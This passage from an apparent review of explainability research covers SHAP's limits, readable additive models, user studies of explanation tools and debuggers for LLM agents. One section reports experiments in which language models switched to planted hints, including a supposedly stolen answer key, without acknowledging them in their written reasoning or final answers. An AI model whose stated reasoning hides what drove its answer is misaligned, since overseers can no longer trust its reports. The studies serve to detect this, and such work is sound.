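In the background test, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations with and without that advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class, and kept as faulty models only those shown to rely on the planted signal. When the test images contained the signal, attribution methods could find a known, visible one such as the tag, but did worse on the blur. When the images lacked the signal, as they might for an engineer who didn't suspect anything, explanations from the faulty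 models were too similar to those from sound models to give a reliable warning. Attribution also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that did not use it.

This is bad news for the lender whose branch office recorded late payers as defaulters, because nobody suspects those labels are wrong. The comparison isn't exact, since all these tests used images. A loan file has named columns, so an attribution chart might at least list the branch code if the model relied heavily on it. But if the model had picked up the error through other columns, nothing on the chart would look odd.

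### When Shapley values can be trusted

Enouen and Liu (2025) proved in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP succeeds on every question about a class of models if and only if those models contain no interactions between inputs. Interactions include synergy, as when debt has a different effect at a higher income, and redundancy, as when income and savings carry the same information. The worked example fails this condition because of its extra 0.20.

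Enouen and Liu turn the theorem into a practical check. The developer trains a generalized additive model (GAM), which cannot represent synergy, on the same data. If the GAM matches the original model's accuracy, they conclude that the developer can generally trust SHAP on that dataset. If the GAM is much less accurate, SHAP's explanations probably leave something out. GAMs do match on many tabular datasets, but there was a large gap in their test on photographs of birds.

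This is more useful than a blanket warning, but the check is weaker than the theorem. Enouen and Liu also prove that when inputs are correlated, GAMs can represent functions that do not meet SHAP's condition. For example, a model that adds income and savings is a GAM even though the two inputs are redundant, so passing the check doesn't rule out redundancy. The theorem also concerns SHAP values as functions over all cases. The counterexample 2 − (x − 1)² has only one input and so no interaction. Plotting its SHAP values for many cases would reveal the curve, but the single value of +2 doesn't show whether to raise or lower x.

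A developer who has trained a GAM that matches the original model can also discard the original and use the GAM.

### Models that people can read directly

A GAM adds up one curve per input. For a yes-or-no outcome, it usually computes the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no:

log-odds = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Suppose the lender's GAM starts from f₀ = 1.0. The income curve gives this applicant +0.3 and the debt curve gives −0.4, so the total is 0.9, which is a 71% chance of repayment. The 75% cut-off corresponds to a total of 1.1, which the applicant would reach if the debt curve gave −0.2 instead. The developer can read from the debt plot how far the applicant's debt would have to fall for that to happen. The result is exact because the plots show everything the model computes. The developer can also change one curve without changing the others.

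Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should use models of this kind for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its readers may not know where. Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and age.

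*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of GAMs and other models on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The best GAMs averaged 86.6%, the same as boosted decision trees that could use interactions, and a random forest averaged 85.5%. The leading GAM fell furthest behind on intensive-care records, where it scored 83.4% and the random forest 86.0%. One author had helped develop that GAM, but the paper compared several rival methods and reported full results for each dataset.

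Rudin's argument is therefore strong for the lender's scoring model. The loss in accuracy is often close to zero, and a lender can measure it on its own data before deciding. But the datasets had between 6 and 57 inputs, and 57 plots are harder to read than six.

Although the curves describe the model exactly, they may also mislead readers about the world. On the COMPAS data about people arrested in Florida, three GAMs had nearly the same AUC, between 74.2% and 74.5%, but one showed almost no effect of race on predicted reoffending and another showed a strong effect. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods choose inputs. The GAM with the nearly flat race plot favoured a few strong inputs, so any racial pattern could enter through inputs correlated with race. An auditor who looked only at that plot might wrongly conclude that race played no part.

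The choice of method also determined which data faults were visible. In the intensive-care records, GAMs built from decision trees showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at a value of 332 for a measure of lung function. The drop could be traced from the plot to a step in preparing the data. Hospitals often did not take this measurement for healthier patients, and somebody had filled the gaps with the average, 332. GAMs that fit smooth curves blurred the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with values close to 332.

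But tree-based GAMs can also show jumps that the true relationship doesn't have. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial data from a smooth curve, the tree-based models showed a jump at a blood pressure of 225. A jump in a plot is therefore a reason to inspect the data, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

Rudin's advice is little help with the lender's agent, which has to read documents and write letters, because nobody has a GAM that does this. However, the agent could read the application and pass the figures to a GAM that makes the decision.

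### Written reasoning and hidden hints

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, so they can produce what looks like an explanation without any added method. The prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describe two ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. It can include something that isn't part of the real reasoning, or leave out something that was causally important to the answer.

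Researchers test for omissions in a model's explanation by planting a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged it. Models switched 10,276 times, not counting switches after a sixth type of hint that only reordered the options.

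Young judged the texts in two ways. In the first, he used another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. In the second, he searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three LLMs.

| Type of hint | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's verdict | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
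| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by Sonnet's verdicts, with 69.7% overall. Model size did not predict the rate. The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. The second method gave 82.6% overall and ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models at 98.9%, while Sonnet's verdicts put it seventh at 68.3%.

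The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, whereas Chen and colleagues had previously reported 39% for it and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the gap between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures partly to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The percentages therefore depend on the test and its judge as well as the model. In all the tests, reasoning text regularly left out something that changed the answer.

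The test may also overstate the problem. Young ran each question without a hint only once. A model that is unsure may change its answer by chance, and on a question with four options, a third of random changes will land on the hinted one. The test then counts the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. The panel of judges also saw only 4,000 characters of each text, a small part of the longest ones.

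The final answers that users see mention the hint even less often. A cruder keyword search found a reference to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possibility is that short answers to multiple-choice questions leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a developer who logs only the agent's final reply loses most of this evidence.

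Suppose a branch manager adds a note to the application saying "I expect this one to be refused." If the agent's reasoning cites the note, the developer has good reason to suspect that it affected the decision. If the reasoning cites only the debt ratio, the decision may still have depended on the note. To check, the developer can delete the note and rerun the application several times, the same remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for attribution. Lyu and colleagues, whose method Young describes, avoid the problem for some tasks by having the model translate the question into program code, which a computer then runs. The code accurately shows how the computer reached the answer, although the translation can still be wrong.

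### Features and circuits inside the network

A more ambitious approach is to read the computation directly. Superposition makes this difficult because concepts share units. In the earlier toy network, an applicant with farm income and student debt produces the values (0.5, 0.87), the sum of those two concepts' directions. Neither unit's value alone shows that the applicant has both.

Researchers look for such directions by training a second network to rewrite the first network's values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They call each direction a feature and name it by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If the list contains the toy network's three directions and the second network can use only positive amounts, the way to rewrite (0.5, 0.87) with the fewest directions is one unit of farm income plus one of student debt, which is correct. But the list might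 also include a single direction for "farmer with student debt", and the second network could then use that one direction instead of two. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the second network and its settings.

Circuit tracing then connects the features. Multiplying a feature's activity by the weights that lead to a later feature gives its contribution to that feature, and the strongest contributions form a graph from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. To check the graph, researchers can replace the original values with the rewritten ones and see whether the model still gives the same output. They can also suppress one feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The second check is more convincing because it tests cause and effect, much like deleting the manager's note.

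The rewritten values never match the originals perfectly, and the difference may contain part of the mechanism. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published circuits for one of the company's Claude models and reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they said, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did.

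Others use internal values for the narrower task of detecting unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate what each layer is computing into words as the model writes each token. They use the Jacobian, a table of how much small changes in one set of values affect another. They then train a classifier on how these words emerge and move through the layers, to detect where the written reasoning departs from the computation. They report that the method also works on other datasets and model designs. Such a classifier has to learn from examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and Young's two methods of labelling the same 10,276 cases differed by about 13 percentage points.

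## Experiments with people: whether explanations help them find faults

A chart can describe a model exactly and still not help a developer find a fault, because the developer may overlook it or explain it away. Researchers test for this by planting a fault, giving people an explanation and counting how many notice the fault. In other experiments, people predict a model's output, since someone who understands a model should be able to do this.

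### Eleven data scientists and six planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work. They then built six of these problems into a task in which a model uses US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists each received the records, a trained model and one explanation tool. Six used the plots of a GAM, and five used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

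The researchers counted a problem as noticed if the participant's answer showed any confusion or suspicion, or called for more testing.

| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly filled missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as different kinds of work | 1 |
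| Redundant inputs | Included two columns with the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too little evidence | Asked for improvements on the basis of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Noticing the two problems that most people found depended little on the tools, since general experience is enough reason to doubt a model trained on 1994 data. Participants noticed the other four problems in 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet on average they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

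The filled-in ages produced a spike at 38, like the sudden drop that filled-in averages caused in the intensive-care records. One GAM user saw the spike, could not explain it and still concluded that it "makes sense". A SHAP user checked the chart with a statistical test and wrote "All's good!", but the test and the chart agreed because both used the faulty ages. Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular. Two others hardly used them, and one said, "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate". The image tests by Adebayo and colleagues had similar results.

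Nobody did the task without a tool, so the study can't show whether the plots helped. The plots did not make the faults obvious, even though participants had a printed tutorial and the questions pointed them to the affected columns, a hint that a developer at work would not get.

### Charts with the labels shuffled

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed people with machine learning experience and received 197 usable responses. Each person saw static images of either GAM or SHAP charts. For 97 of them, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

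People who saw these nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than other participants did and were just as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for deployment, and few in any group voiced a suspicion. The researchers had shuffled the names without changing the model, so people who lowered their opinion of the model blamed the wrong component. A developer who made this mistake would look for a fault in the model when the explanation tool was broken.

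When participants were asked what the score axis meant in the explanation of a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately and 54.6% did not understand it at all, often mistaking it for the model's prediction. GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, and were more sceptical of the model when the chart made no sense. This favours readable models for the lender's scoring system, in addition to the argument from faithfulness.

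More experienced people gave lower deployment ratings, but experience did not guarantee that they would notice faults. One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in a shuffled GAM chart, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

### When the explanation contains the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether better explanations would produce better results, using an explanation designed to make the answer obvious. They trained one image classifier to detect buses and trains. They trained a second on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled "bus or train", so it was really a car detector. The 43 participants, who had some machine learning experience, studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12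 new images and which one a company should deploy.

One group worked without explanations. Others saw saliency maps from one of two standard methods. The rest saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers generated by simple rules so that the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right choice. Some participants saw maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them while answering.

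People without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for people who could see the oracle maps throughout. No group did significantly better than the one without explanations. But each group had only about six people, and its average was uncertain by about ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The oracle maps did help people describe the fault. Five of the 12 who saw them mentioned how the faulty model treated cars, compared with one of the six who saw no maps and three of the 24 who saw standard ones. This could matter more to a developer than the score, because knowing that the model mistakes cars for buses is a reason to check the labels on the car photographs.

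Maps could also distract participants. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring never changed the answer for images in which the model had found no vehicle. Only three of the 24 with standard maps noticed this. Im and colleagues suggest that people with maps read them one at a time instead of looking for patterns across the examples.

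### Guessing a classifier's mistakes

In an earlier experiment, members of the general public did worse when given explanations. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online workers photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong one from five options. Some also saw five saliency maps for each photograph. Accuracy was 81% without the maps and 73% with them. In a second, stricter experiment, where both groups saw the same photographs and were kept separate, accuracy was 73% without the maps and 63% with them.

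The maps did the most harm when the classifier had confused similar objects or relied on the background, for example by answering "shower curtain" because the photograph showed a bathroom. In the second experiment, accuracy on these background errors fell from 59% to 41%, though there were only 18 such photographs. Developers particularly want to catch this type of fault.

The task's artificial design may have worked against the maps. Shen and Huang drew the four wrong options at random from a list of 1,000 labels, so the classifier's answer was often the only one related to the photograph. Participants could then pick it by common sense, and the five unfamiliar maps may mainly have confused them.

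*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that saliency maps helped people learn which image features a classifier responded to and predict its output on new images. However, people with maps predicted the output correctly only 60.7% of the time. One reason the paper gives is that a saliency map, like a LIME explanation of a photograph, can highlight only features that occupy a region of the image.

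### Showing people where the model goes wrong

Choosing better examples may help more than changing the explanation method. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues asked 46 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a neural network would classify apartments as low-, medium- or high-priced. To explain the network's decisions, they gave 24 participants LIME explanations and the other 22 SHAP explanations. They replaced input names such as "crime rate" with codes because people in a trial run had relied on what they knew about housing instead of reading the explanations.

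At first the LIME and SHAP groups scored about the same. The researchers then added explanations of apartments that the network had misclassified, along with counterfactual examples, here apartments close to the border between two price classes. The number of people who predicted the network's answers correctly rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. Part of this gain may be practice, because participants answered the same questions about the same apartments again. But the advice to show such examples is plausible, since comparing similar cases on either side of a border helps people see where it lies. The lender's developer could put the refused applicant at 42% next to a similar one at 39% whom the model approved.

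Participants also complained about how SHAP's software scaled its charts. It drew long bars even when every input contributed little, so people who didn't check the numbers on the axis mistook weak inputs for strong ones. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale.

### Six displays of a biased lender

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied how the design of a display affects whether people notice that a model is unfair. Their model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. The researchers showed 438 people seven cases, one of which paired a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions. Each person saw one of six common displays.

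LIME shows a bar chart with a table, ELI5 shows a coloured table, and SHAP's waterfall and force plots stack or line up each input's contribution. Ceteris-Paribus plots show how the output changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. Anchors shows an if-then rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. After each case, participants answered questions about what the model had decided and why, whether it was fair, and how much they trusted it. The table gives the average total scores.

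| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. In the statistical analysis, perceived bias accounted for this. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, so each point of comprehension went with a loss of about 0.63 points of trust through perceived bias. Once the researchers allowed for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

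Comparing the comprehension scores is somewhat unfair to Ceteris-Paribus plots. The questions were about which input mattered most and which way it pushed the decision, but these plots aren't designed to rank inputs. They show what would happen if one input changed, which Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest is what a developer should be asking.

Three further experiments with 380 new participants tested cause and effect. Kaufman and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

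- Adding explicit values to the Ceteris-Paribus plots raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the biased model with a fairer one, behind the same display, lowered perceived bias by 0.33 and raised trust by 0.44. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%).
- Two versions of one display showed the same biased model. One was simple, to make the bias easy to see, and the other had extra plots that made it harder to see. People trusted the model more with the extra plots, by 0.20, although they understood it almost equally well.

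The last effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the more trusting group would outscore one from the other group only about 56% of the time. But it means a supplier could make a biased model more acceptable by cluttering its chart, without saying anything false.

Most of these participants were beginners or had no machine learning experience, so the results apply better to loan officers than to developers. People also know to look for sex discrimination, and some participants judged even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were on its list of inputs. They would have no such cue to look for the lender's mislabelled branch records.

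### Feeling informed and performing better

After the first task in Jalali and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 people asked said that the second of two apartments had been easier, but none of those 15 had answered its questions correctly. Studies that measure only satisfaction or trust would miss this gap between how easy people find a task and how well they do it.

Even an empty explanation can make people feel informed. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) draws on an experiment at a library photocopier, where 60% of people let a stranger go first with no reason given, but 93% did when the stranger's reason was "because I have to make copies". In the 2019 study, 30 people used a nutrition app to choose meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten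 saw placebo explanations (for example, that the app needed their details because the algorithm needed them), and ten saw more informative ones.

| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Placebo | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations, so there was no algorithm for anyone to understand. The salad result could be luck. If the twenty people were split at random into two groups of ten, the four who chose salad would all be in the same group about 9% of the time. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found the opposite effect on behaviour when people judged whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI in the group that saw bogus explanations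 than in the group that saw none. The effect on reliance therefore probably depends on the task and on how confident people are in their own judgement.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. Few of the other experiments did this, though Kaur and colleagues' shuffled charts come close. Without a placebo, an experiment can't rule out that a rise in trust comes from the mere presence of a chart.

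Explanations that do contain information can also leave people overconfident. People tend to think they understand how something like a crossbow works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in a lending scenario, first with 40 people under observation and then with 107 online workers. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and with cells shaded according to their SHAP values. They rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers tested them on it. One cause the researchers suggest, which applies to any list of inputs, is that being able to name the parts of a system makes people feel they know how the parts work together.

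Questionnaires can measure how well people feel able to follow a system's decisions, but not how well they can actually follow them. *How Do Users Experience Traceability of AI Systems?* (Schrills and Franke, 2023) uses a scale called Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA), which measures this feeling with or without any records. People rate six statements from 1 to 6, two each on transparency, understanding ("I understand what the system does with the information") and prediction. *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) tested the scale on 317 users of a German contact-tracing app and 230 users of Spotify. Answers to the six statements were highly consistent with each other (0.93 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect), and people with higher scores tended to trust the system more. *Development and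 validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) offers a newer questionnaire that also covers how much transparency people want. Consistent answers show that such a scale measures one feeling reliably, but people who wrongly believe they can follow a system can answer just as consistently.

Schrills and Franke therefore paired the scale with a test. Eighty people watched a simulated insulin-delivery system that disclosed more or less of its calculation, and after more than 60 observations they predicted its results. The level of disclosure affected SIPA scores only after repeated observations, and scores generally fell over time. Schrills and Franke warn that when a system discloses a lot, people's feeling of awareness may no longer match how well they predict. Most of the other experiments lasted an hour or less, so they could have missed effects of this kind. To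 address the mismatch, Schrills and Franke suggest giving users prediction tasks. The lender could ask its developers to predict the agent's decisions on 20 old applications before they say how well they understand it.

### Recent experiments with developers

*Beyond the Traceback*, a 2026 experiment with ordinary Python code, used an LLM to rewrite error messages as either short, practical advice or longer guidance. Here too, the programmers thought the rewritten messages were better but did not reliably fix more bugs, fix them faster or need fewer attempts.

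*XSearch* (2026) reports a clear gain on another task, choosing the correct piece of code from several plausible candidates. Its explanations highlight each concept in the developer's request and the lines of code that match it. One group with these explanations chose correctly 85% of the time, more often than expert programmers without them. This is likely because developers could check each highlight by reading the line. They can't check a SHAP bar that way, because it doesn't correspond to anything they can read in a deep network.

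Experiments in which developers judge or repair learned models tend to be small. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that an image classifier should not use. The task is close to real debugging, but six students cannot represent professional developers. *ExCritique* (2026) compares an interactive tool for judging AI-generated explanations with a spreadsheet that holds the same information, a fairer baseline than giving people nothing. All 16 participants, 12 of them PhD students, used both.

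Such a design needs fewer people than one with separate groups, because it compares each person with themselves. With separate groups and one planted fault per person, an experiment would need about 150 developers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who find the fault.

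## Trials of tools that trace a failure to its source

When the lender's agent wrongly refuses an applicant, a developer can look for the source in the record of that run or in the model's training data. Researchers have built tools for both searches and tested most of them on small groups of people or on benchmarks with known answers.

### Why raw logs defeat their readers

Run traces are usually too long to read from start to finish. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study of coding agents whose average run contained between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need over an hour to read an average run from the agent with the shortest runs and about 60 hours for the one with the longest. Much of this text is redundant because prompts often repeat standing instructions and earlier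 messages.

The log also doesn't mark the fault, because an agent can fail silently where a traditional program would throw an exception (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). The lender's agent might open last year's policy at step 3, compare the applicant's 42% with the old limit of 40% at step 9, and write the refusal at step 12, and every step would look successful.

Even paid experts don't read traces in full. For the *TRAIL* benchmark (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked the errors in 148 traces. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each, although the traces averaged roughly 290,000 tokens for web research tasks and 620,000 for software tasks, so they must have searched the text and skipped parts of it.

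### A debugger for agents

Ordinary debuggers let programmers pause a program, inspect it and run it one line at a time. Hutter and Pradel's AgentStepper adapts this to coding agents. It displays a run as two conversations in adjacent columns, one between the agent program and the LLM and the other between the agent program and its tools.

A separate LLM condenses each message into one sentence. It also receives the previous message, so it can summarise only what has changed. The developer can open the full text of any message and compare it with another.

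AgentStepper lets developers set breakpoints before and after every LLM call and tool call. While the agent is paused, they can edit the prompt, the reply, the tool call or the tool's result, then let the run continue. The lender's developer could put this year's policy in place of the one the search returned and see whether the agent then approves the loan. AgentStepper also saves a version of the agent's files after each tool call, so developers have a history of code changes, including any the agent later discards. Connecting it to three existing agents required changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

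Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper on six computer science students and six PhD candidates, split into two groups of six. One group used AgentStepper, and the other read the log files in a code editor. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck repeating the same edit. They then had to find the bug in the agent's program for each of two other failed runs, with 12 minutes per run. The researchers left one AgentStepper user out of the bug tasks because that person already knew the two agents.

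| Result | Log files | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Found the bug in a program-repair agent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the bug in an environment-setup agent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Both bugs together | 17% | 60% |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference on the bug tasks, but an exact test gives weaker evidence. If the tool made no difference, a split at least as favourable to it as 3 of 5 against 1 of 6 would occur by chance about 20% of the time. Pooling the two bugs lowers this to about 5%, but counts each person twice.

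### Why comprehension barely rose

Most of the 14 questions were about what had happened in the run, and participants could copy the answers straight from the log files. One question was which Python packages the agent had installed, which a text search can find. Participants could probably find many of the answers in 25 minutes. A better display makes the answers easier to find but adds little that a patient reader couldn't get from the logs.

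The bug in the program-repair agent was different, because the log was misleading. The agent's tool reported success, but the proposed fix never reached the code. AgentStepper's history of code changes showed the discrepancy, which suggests that AgentStepper helps most when it records something the log leaves out. The other bug fits this explanation less well, since a failed connection to a Docker container would normally leave error messages in a log. For that bug, the one-sentence summaries may have helped people find the right place within 12 minutes.

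The groups were also too small to reveal a modest gain in comprehension. Scores varied widely in both groups, and people who knew LLM agents generally did better whichever tool they used. AgentStepper users rated their own performance on the comprehension task significantly higher than the other group did, although the groups' scores differed by only three points. The experiments with explanations also found a gap between how informed people felt and how often they were right.

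The participants worked with recorded runs, so the study tested AgentStepper's display and not its breakpoints or live editing.

### Editing messages and drawing the run as a graph

AGDebugger (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. According to *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), the developer can edit a message and reset the team to an earlier point. If the lender had one agent that finds the policy and another that applies it, the developer could correct the first agent's message and watch what the second one does. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) lists AGDebugger's 14-person user study as qualitative. Such a study can show how people correct a team of agents, but not how many more faults they find with the tool.

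In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents before building their tool, VibeTrace. Participants distrusted the agent's own summaries because they gave no evidence for what the agent claimed to have done. They also complained that logs showed only isolated symptoms, such as a failed command, so they had to work out the cause themselves.

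VibeTrace draws a run as a graph in which each node is a recorded action, such as reading a file or running a command. Larger nodes took longer, more opaque ones used more tokens, and failed ones are red. The user can start a new branch from any earlier node and keep all the work before it. The graph shows the old and new branches together.

Yan and colleagues tested the display by giving 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about real runs. Each person answered five using VibeTrace's graph and five using the ordinary terminal output, with the formats swapped for half the group. People were 95% accurate with the graph, taking an average of 44 seconds per question, and 76% accurate with the terminal output, taking 100 seconds. Unlike in the AgentStepper trial, each person served as their own comparison. However, the questions covered only portions of sessions, and choosing from a list of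 answers is easier than finding an unknown bug.

A case from a separate study with eight experienced users comes closer to real diagnosis. One user had asked for a web page comparing two interface designs but didn't get it. The graph showed three red nodes. One was a search service temporarily refusing requests, which did no lasting harm. The other two had the same cause. The agent had no tool for writing files, so it tried to pass a whole document through a single command, which was too long, and then called a writing tool it didn't have. The user could fix this by granting write access. But the user learned the root cause from the agent's own closing summary, the kind of evidence that interviewees distrusted.

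Zhao and colleagues found similar gains with AgentGUI, which displays runs by several kinds of agent in one interface. Their eight participants each used it for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

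### A display for written reasoning

A model's reasoning before a single answer can also be too long to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged over 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions. The tool uses an LLM to divide the reasoning into phases, such as restating the problem, breaking it down and checking a candidate answer, and to summarise each one. Users see either nested boxes, read from top to bottom, or a timeline, read from left to right, and can open any part to see the original text. The researchers tried a third design, a network of nodes and arrows, on four experts but dropped it because crossing lines made dense reasoning hard to follow.

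Eighteen people from varied backgrounds, some outside computing, then tried both displays and the raw text. They understood the reasoning more accurately with either display than with the raw text, and felt that it took less effort. Felder and colleagues don't claim that the written reasoning matches the model's internal process, and tests with planted hints have shown that it often leaves out something that changed the answer. ReTrace can help a developer understand the written reasoning more quickly, but that reasoning may be incomplete.

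### Trials run by a tool's own makers

The makers of each of these tools also ran its trial. Such trials can show that people learn the tool within an hour, that it beats the alternative the makers chose, and which parts confuse people. The last finding may be the most useful. In *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), five researchers rated a tool that draws program-repair runs as graphs. All three ratings of its value for analysis had a median of 5 out of 5. One participant gave the lowest possible rating when asked whether the graph was interpretable without guessing, and others wanted short summaries on the nodes. The study didn't measure whether the tool helped anyone understand a run better, but the designers can use the complaints to decide what to fix.

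With six people in each group, even five successes against one would not be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.08). Comparing each person with themselves, as in the VibeTrace and AgentGUI trials, eases that problem, but a tool's makers may still unintentionally write questions that suit it because they know what its display shows. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that both interfaces contained the same categories of information and telling participants where to look.

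The results depend as much on what each tool is compared with. AgentStepper's control group had a code editor, although Hutter and Pradel note that OpenAI and LangChain offer log viewers with search and filters. None of the scored trials compared the new display with giving the log to an LLM and asking what went wrong, which many developers would now try first. Participants in these trials only answered questions or described a bug, so the results don't show whether the tools helped anyone repair an agent sooner.

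### Asking an LLM to find the faulty step

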